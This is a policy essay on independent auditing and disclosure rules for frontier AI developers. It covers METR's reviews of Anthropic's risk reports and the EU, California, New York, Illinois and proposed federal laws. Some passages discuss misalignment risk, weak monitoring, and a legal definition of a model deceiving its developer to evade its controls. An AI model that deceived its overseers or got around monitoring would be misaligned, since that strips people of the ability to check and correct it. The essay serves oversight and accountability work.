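Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The improvement was modest, but the experiment changed only the auditors' incentives, not the limits or the penalties for breaking them.

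AI developers also choose their own evaluators, so the lesson about conflicts of interest applies well to them. The rest is harder to apply. The experiment changed several things at once, so a government that adopted only the central pool might not get the same results. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, and a regulator that could punish a factory once it had an honest report. Without such a regulator, an honest audit of an AI company might change nothing.

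Rechecking is the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a second engineer could repeat a reading with the same kind of instrument in the same chimney. AI evaluators can't do the same for the risk that people lose control of an AI system because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A partial substitute would be to test the auditors with planted faults, as the AuditBench experiments did. A regulator could slip a model with a known flaw into an auditor's workload and see whether she finds it.

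Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

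### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026). Its work on Anthropic during 2026 shows how much an outside group can learn without publication, and how much its readers then have to take on trust.

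Anthropic argues in published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report with access to non-public material. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. It also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what had changed after Anthropic responded.

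METR reviewed two parts of the next risk report, from August, on very different terms. The first review, in October, covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they credited this mainly to its models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

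Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions while the company was checking it. This is to Anthropic's credit, but the right to veto makes the published reviews hard to interpret as a group, because the public might not hear about one that a company blocked.

The November assessment went much deeper. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models help to build their successors could advance faster than anyone can check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic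 offered, which included training measurements, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or by three times, and the team didn't fully agree. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgement very uncertain.

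METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

| Question | What METR saw | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress on benchmarks sped up? | Scores for released and unreleased models | The released models, by testing them |
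| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Internal analyses and interviews with staff | METR's estimate and how unsure it is |
| Will anything soon slow progress down? | Internal data on possible bottlenecks | Only the conclusion that METR found none |
| Did the public risk report match the private one? | Both versions | The public version, and METR's account of the other |

The scores for unreleased models matter a great deal because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump with the Mythos models. METR also took these scores partly on trust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews.

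METR's access was most valuable where it could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa describes the difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and judged this more likely too high than too low, but added that it had plausibly passed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the company was to a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

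Anthropic had a respectable reason for the redactions. If AI research is moving dangerously fast, a detailed account of how one company sped it up could make things worse. But the same details are commercially valuable, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can't separate the safety motive from the commercial one. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even the people who saw everything were unsure what it meant, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

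METR could easily publish a hash of its unredacted report. If Congress or a court later obtained the full version, anyone could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Access that a company can refuse

Critics of such audits object first that the company decides what the auditor sees. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, although METR got more access than it had expected. A company can also overwhelm an auditor with documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He argues that auditors mainly need access to staff, who can explain which documents matter.

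Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team and says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It adds that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These are promises, though, and a company could reduce access just when an auditor got close to something embarrassing.

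A legal right of access would be stronger, because the auditor could demand what the company hadn't offered and a court could enforce the demand. But she would still depend on employees who were willing to talk to learn what to demand. Until such rights exist, auditors can at least publish the limits of their work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where it says otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers discount findings that rest on hidden evidence, though it doesn't help them account for evidence the auditor never saw.

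### Dependence without payment

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that has built its reputation on access to these companies also needs them to keep granting it. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve when access is what the evaluator needs most.

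Evaluators' friendships with company staff may be a bigger problem than money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that evaluators work inside AI companies. Chiodo imagines them going to staff drinks on Fridays and finding it awkward to criticise their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei says that Anthropic couldn't redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

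METR's record so far counts against the stronger form of this worry. Weeks before a planned share sale, it told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company's report had understated the acceleration. It has been critical of OpenAI too. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a pilot test uncovered several new vulnerabilities. But a few good reports from one unusually committed nonprofit don't show what commercial auditors would do when their income depends on their clients. Gujarat's auditors had professional credentials, and most of them still wrote what their clients wanted. Assigning auditors at random and rechecking their work would be more reliable than trusting their good character, and a public body would have to do both because no company will volunteer for an auditor it can't choose.

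### Too few auditors

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. If he is right, auditing the largest developers would require a second workforce of experts. These people are already scarce, and developers can usually pay them more than auditors can.

METR's November assessment suggests a smaller number. It took roughly 28 person-weeks to examine one question at one company. At that rate, examining four such questions at each of five companies every year would take about a dozen people working full time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, and repeating the work for each model would take around forty people. That many people with the right skills might be hard to find, but the number isn't absurd for companies of this size. These staffing figures assume that the companies cooperate, however, and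 METR wasn't trying to detect deliberate deception.

Some audits don't need an AI specialist. Gomez and colleagues divide audits by what they cover. Tests of a model's abilities and safeguards require scarce experts, and the results go out of date quickly because people invent new jailbreaks. Ordinary security and IT auditors can do much of the work of checking who can access the weights, or whether the company would notice an intruder. Checking who had the authority to stop a launch takes even less technical knowledge, and the results stay current longer because companies change their committees less often than their models.

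A company's own internal auditors, who report to the board and can see far more than an outside auditor, could do some of this work. Gomez and colleagues accept that an in-house team raises more doubts about independence than an external one, and suggest an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Such a team would help a board that wants to know the truth, but the public would learn what it found only if the board chose to tell them.

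### Trusting people who have seen the evidence

Even when an auditor is honest and competent, the public has to accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. She thinks outside investigators should for now concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, rather than on asking the public to trust their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own judgement on difficult scientific questions.

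Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator releases only a verdict, a careless investigation looks the same as a thorough one, and a company can hire whoever is easiest to please. Cotra adds that rival companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, since sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult.

Her standard is demanding, and METR's report on Anthropic fell well short of it six weeks later because of the redactions. The report still gave the public a better estimate than the company had offered, along with a warning about how much was missing. But it supports her view that confidential audits should add to published evidence, not give companies a reason to publish less.

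Uninvited researchers can supply some of that evidence. They choose their own questions and owe the developer nothing. But testing a model's safeguards often means asking it for things that the company's terms forbid, so these researchers can lose their accounts or be sued for doing what invited testers do under contract. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find.

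Brundage and colleagues support similar protection, but only for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, and only if it leaves no gap in liability for real harm. Requiring good practice is sensible, since a criminal caught extracting instructions for an attack could otherwise claim to be doing research. The company shouldn't decide who qualifies, because it could then protect only the researchers it likes.

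A protected researcher still couldn't have read the data that Anthropic removed from METR's report. But she could test each new public model when it came out, without asking permission, and publish results that readers could compare with the conclusions of the auditors the company had given access.

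## What current laws require of open and closed developers

An uninvited researcher can test what a developer has released but can't force it to reveal anything else. The European Union's AI Act and newer state laws in California, New York and Illinois now require some developers to disclose more. Each law specifies what developers must publish and what they must report only to officials, and Illinois also requires an annual audit. Of the four, only the EU's law sets different requirements for open-source and closed models.

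### What open-source developers can skip in Europe

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to do four things:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, for regulators who ask for it
- give businesses that build on the model information about its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who have opted out of letting others mine their work for data
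- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source models from the two documentation duties. To qualify, a developer has to release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

The developer still needs the copyright policy and the training summary because an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. Recital 104, one of the explanatory notes that precede the law's articles, gives this reason. The researcher with the kite question had the same problem when she had only the weights.

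The summary won't always help the people who want it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published a template for it in July 2025. Developers have to name their main datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. Smaller companies can list fewer. A photographer's website that supplied a few hundred pictures could easily be missing from the list.

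The relief for open developers mostly covers documents that the public would never have seen, so open and closed developers owe the public much the same information. Open developers owe less to regulators and to the businesses that use their models. There is a decent case for this, since a university that gives a model away has no contract with those businesses and earns nothing to pay for the paperwork. The businesses can also test the weights themselves, but the weights don't include the developer's own test results, and a small business may not have the staff to repeat the tests.

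A model loses this relief if it poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk, though the developer can contest it, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. By the rough calculation earlier, the larger of the first Apertus models used about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

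The developer of a model above the threshold must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open licence doesn't make a model less able to help someone attack a power station, so it makes sense to withdraw the relief here.

### Which licences count as open

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give its view of which models qualify for the open-source label, which saves developers work. A licence can qualify if it requires users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. It doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if users above a certain size need separate permission. The developer also can't charge for access to the model. Meta's Llama licences don't qualify because they require companies with more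 than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence.

As a rule of thumb under the guidelines, people who modify someone else's model become responsible for the new version as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The hobbyist who made the pharmacy's chatbot less cautious would have used a tiny fraction of that, so he wouldn't owe the AI Office any documentation. The patient might still have a claim against somebody under other laws.

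### External evaluators and enforcement

The AI Act doesn't itself require outside evaluation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. But developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable because evaluators are so scarce, but a company that doesn't want to be evaluated has little reason to search hard.

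Signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for. A company can provide the access by publishing the weights, so open release counts towards this one duty, but it doesn't replace the evaluation before launch.

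A signatory to the code doesn't have to meet its security standards for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Each powerful open release therefore reduces what some closed developers have to protect. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

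Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The business reporter Gao notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that the AI Office can also order a developer to take a model off the market. Such an order would work much better against a closed model than against one that people have already downloaded.

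The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can be fined for ignoring a request or giving incomplete or misleading information.

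The office may not have enough people to use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. The Commission has opened complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on models, and whistleblowers, which should help a small office decide where to look.

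The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, postponed some rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and others until August 2028. It also added a ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The act's bans apply to open-source systems, many of which are exempt from its other rules.

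### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The larger Apertus model would have needed about 16 times as much computing power to reach California's threshold. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

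California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of models it uses only internally. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

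The law would only partly prevent the manoeuvre described earlier, in which a company raised a threshold on Friday and released its model on Monday. The company would have to publish the new framework and a justification for the change, but it would have 30 days to do so, and nobody could reject the justification. The law is stricter with a company that breaks its framework without changing it. The state's attorney general can then seek up to $1 million per violation.

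Some information goes only to officials. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies.

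The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model and theft of its weights only if someone is hurt or killed. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model does less harm than that, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls and thereby showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Going by public accounts, the break-in at Hugging Face would have been reportable only under that last test. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether it met the test, but the state wants reports within 15 days.

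New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and then signed a much-revised version in March 2026, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. The final wording, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs from California's in a few important ways:

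- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have good reason to believe one has happened.
- Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.
- Large developers have to register with the state and name their main owners.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including new reporting duties.

New York left out the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. The California law forbids retaliation and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on what they have done about the complaint. If an employee who sues shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

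Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law requires any particular safety test. A developer could therefore publish a complete report about fairly easy tests. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a state attorney general grounds to act against a company that presents easy tests as hard ones. But a statement made reasonably and in good faith is allowed even if it turns out to be wrong.

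### Who decides what to black out

Companies can redact the documents they publish under the state laws to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

These rules improve on purely voluntary disclosure because readers can see that something is missing, and the company can't immediately destroy what it removed. But the company first decides what to remove, and neither California nor New York routinely checks whether the removal was justified. The attorney general could argue in court that a redaction wasn't "necessary", as the law requires, but would have to suspect a problem with a passage that nobody outside the company had read. "Trade secrets" is also a broad category that might cover much of what Anthropic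 removed from METR's report, even if it would have been useful to the public.

### Do the state laws treat open weights differently?

None of the three state laws exempts open-weight models or adds duties for them. Each defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights triggers the same report as launching a chatbot. SB 53 mentions open source only once, in requiring the state's technology department to consult "the open-source community" before it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

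The same wording still affects open and closed developers differently. The frameworks must explain how a company secures its *unreleased* weights, a requirement that no longer applies once the company puts them online. The duty to report incidents also means less for an open model, because a closed developer can see much of what its customers do, while an open developer may first learn of a disaster from the news. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its knowledge. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces her memo, but the final text of the act doesn't contain that provision. It does let a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which open developers will often be able to do.

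An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have been harder to reconcile with open release because it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills it compared, and concluded that states have tended to pass laws close to what companies were already doing.

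The size thresholds probably matter more than any provision on openness could. The Allen Institute and the Swiss universities are far below them. A small company that released the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish only basic facts about it, however dangerous the model was, and report critical safety incidents. But the state laws' main fines apply only to large developers. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

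### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) explains the reasoning. If governments regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, they may act too late. AI companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices. Public bodies then check what the companies say. The disclosures also give legislators evidence for writing better laws later.

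Current laws do more to make developers report on themselves than to let officials check those reports. SB 53 gives officials reports and lets the attorney general sue, but it doesn't itself give them a right to test a model or search a company's records. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to the bill in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. The RAISE Act lost a similar duty. Large developers must now disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

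Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much depends on choices the state is making now, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and which incident reports to prioritize. Several contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports, which gives them useful experience and some interest in the approach looking workable.

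### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois was the first state to require outside verification. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Most of the law resembles the other two, but from January 2028 it also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year.

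The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company to give her all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. METR had no such legal right of access at Anthropic. The company can make her read documents on its premises, forbid her to copy or remove them, and limit her note-taking. Those limits resemble the clean rooms that Gomez and colleagues describe, though a ban on notes would make a complicated audit very difficult.

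Her report must contain:

- whether the company has substantially complied, with an explanation of any important failures and recommendations for fixing them
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority
- her methods and the kinds of information she reviewed
- the names of the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest
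- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy it has redacted itself, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Only the attorney general can sue under the act.

The redactions may be the biggest weakness. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The legislators exempted any unredacted copy officials obtain from public records requests, so they seem to have expected officials to get one sometimes. If officials can't, the auditor will know what the company removed, but a confidentiality agreement may stop her from telling the people who could act on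 it. DLA Piper also notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls".

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Those are good rules, but an auditor can still lose the client by reporting bad news, as in Gujarat.

Employees who help the auditor may also be taking a risk. The act's whistleblower protection has the same gap as California's, and doesn't cover reports to the auditor, even though the act requires the audit. A safety researcher who tells the auditor which test to ask about might have to rely on another law if the company calls it a breach of confidentiality.

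SB 315 applies equally to open-weight models. If a company publishes its weights, the auditor would check things that can't be determined from them, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised before the release. Such companies have to keep each audit report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years, but it isn't obvious when a model that anyone can still copy stops being deployed.

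### Who may call themselves an auditor?

California is regulating AI auditors before it requires anyone to hire them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

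The two laws are meant to work together. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write the standards, while AB 1405 bars unregistered people from offering or conducting AI audits. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified for both bills. Neither account describes a duty on developers to be audited, so for now California will have registered auditors but won't require frontier developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits but have no register of auditors.

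Requiring auditors to register could stop companies from hiring unqualified auditors who are friendly to them. But it would do harm if the state defined an audit so broadly that it covered a researcher who downloads a model, tests it and publishes her findings. Much of the value of open weights comes from letting people examine them without permission.

### Cost, overlap and weak standards

Compulsory audits were contentious with some industry groups, according to FMG's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. The objection about cost is the easiest to answer. For the smallest company that Illinois covers, with revenue just over $500 million, the basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost about 0.1% of a year's revenue. If an audit also took up the time of the best safety researchers, its full cost would be higher than the invoice. But Illinois doesn't require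 audits of university laboratories and small start-ups, which could least afford them.

Overlap is a more serious problem. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a growing patchwork of state laws, and a company might have to report the same incident to three states under two different deadlines. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers for similar reasons. But the three laws share most of their wording, and DLA Piper thinks they are becoming a national standard in practice. A company can write one framework that satisfies all of them. Each law lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its whole act only if the substitute includes comparable audits.

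Pritzker said Congress should have acted but hadn't, the Daily Herald reported. A federal law would be simpler for everyone, but it could replace the states' requirements with weaker ones. How much of those requirements survives may depend on federal proposals such as the FRONTIER Act.

The strongest objection is that auditors have no settled standards to apply. Illinois tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but mostly not for AI. An auditor could also do the job perfectly and still approve a company that had followed a weak framework. Supporters can reply that the audits don't begin until 2028, which gives California's working groups and organisations like AVERI time to develop standards, and that standards often improve once people have to use them. Even a narrow audit could catch a company that promised a test and never ran it, but a clean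 report wouldn't mean that the model is safe.

| Law | What the developer publishes | What only officials receive | Who audits | Does open release change the duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, if they ask | No regular audit; the AI Office can evaluate a model | Yes: qualifying open-source models need no technical documentation or information for businesses |
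| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Summary of training content; signatories of the code may also owe summaries of their safety documents | Documentation, risk assessments, serious incidents | Outside evaluators under the voluntary code, with exceptions; the AI Office can also evaluate | No: the relief doesn't apply |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report at release | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Nobody; the company says how far it used outsiders | No |
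| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework; report at release | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use; ownership details | Nobody; the company says how far it used outsiders | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Safety framework; report at release; redacted audit report and summary | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | An independent auditor, whom the company chooses and pays, every year | No |

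## Proposals that separate auditing from open release

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but nobody will have to judge whether the framework is adequate. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have licensed inspectors make that judgment. It also separates auditing from open release, since no developer would have to publish weights, and those that did would still have to be audited.

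Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. It developed from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader discussion draft the two had released in June.

### Three tiers of developer

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
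| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | A public safety framework; an annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

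Universities fall below these thresholds. Pre-training the largest OLMo 3 model took just over 1% of the computing power that would make its developer a frontier developer, according to the rough formula of six operations per weight per token.

The revenue tests could leave some wealthy companies lightly regulated. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion from investors and spent most of it on training, but had no product and earned only $40 million, would stay in the bottom tier, which requires neither a safety framework nor an audit.

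The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, as they have tended to do, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

The report that accompanies a new model has to give the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework, and how far outsiders took part. A developer in the bottom tier may have no framework, and so no assessment to report. No developer in any tier has to describe its training data, so a photographer could not rely on these reports to find out whether a company used her pictures.

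### Following the rules and having good ones

Suppose a company's framework promises one afternoon of testing whether its model can help with biological weapons. If the company does this and keeps careful records, it should pass a compliance audit, because it did what it promised.

The annual audit of large developers is a compliance audit, with rules very close to those in Illinois. The bill adds one protection against weak frameworks by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements that every framework has to meet.

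For very large developers, a licensed organization would also judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate. The process has tight deadlines:

1. At least every six months, the organization sends a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company describes in writing how it will carry out any recommended corrections.
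3. Within seven more days, the organization gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary its response and the opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to the company and the government at once improves on current practice. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, but under the bill a company couldn't stop an unwelcome report from reaching the government. The organization must also describe any important limits on what it could see. The bill doesn't require the company to accept the recommendations, though later regulations could.

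The standard for "adequate" is harder to apply than the deadlines. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose assessors agree that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and that the worst accident it could cause would cost $1 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of that accident at 1% expects a loss of $10 billion and approves the safeguards, while one who puts it at 10% expects a loss of $100 billion and rejects them. Nobody has a settled method for deciding which of them is right. The test also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them, so a company's customers could enjoy most of the benefits while strangers bear most of the risk.

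The company chooses its own assessor, as the factories did in Gujarat. Licensing should exclude the worst candidates, since applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. The Under Secretary must revoke an organization's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had caught the problem and the company ignored its advice. Those rules give an assessor some reason to be strict, but it would still know that a strict assessment could lose it a client.

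Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed organization only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity might be necessary to get anyone to take the work, because one lawsuit over a $1 billion disaster would destroy most firms that could do it. But victims could not recover damages from an assessor that was merely careless.

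### Three audiences

| Document | Auditor or assessor | Commerce Department | Public |
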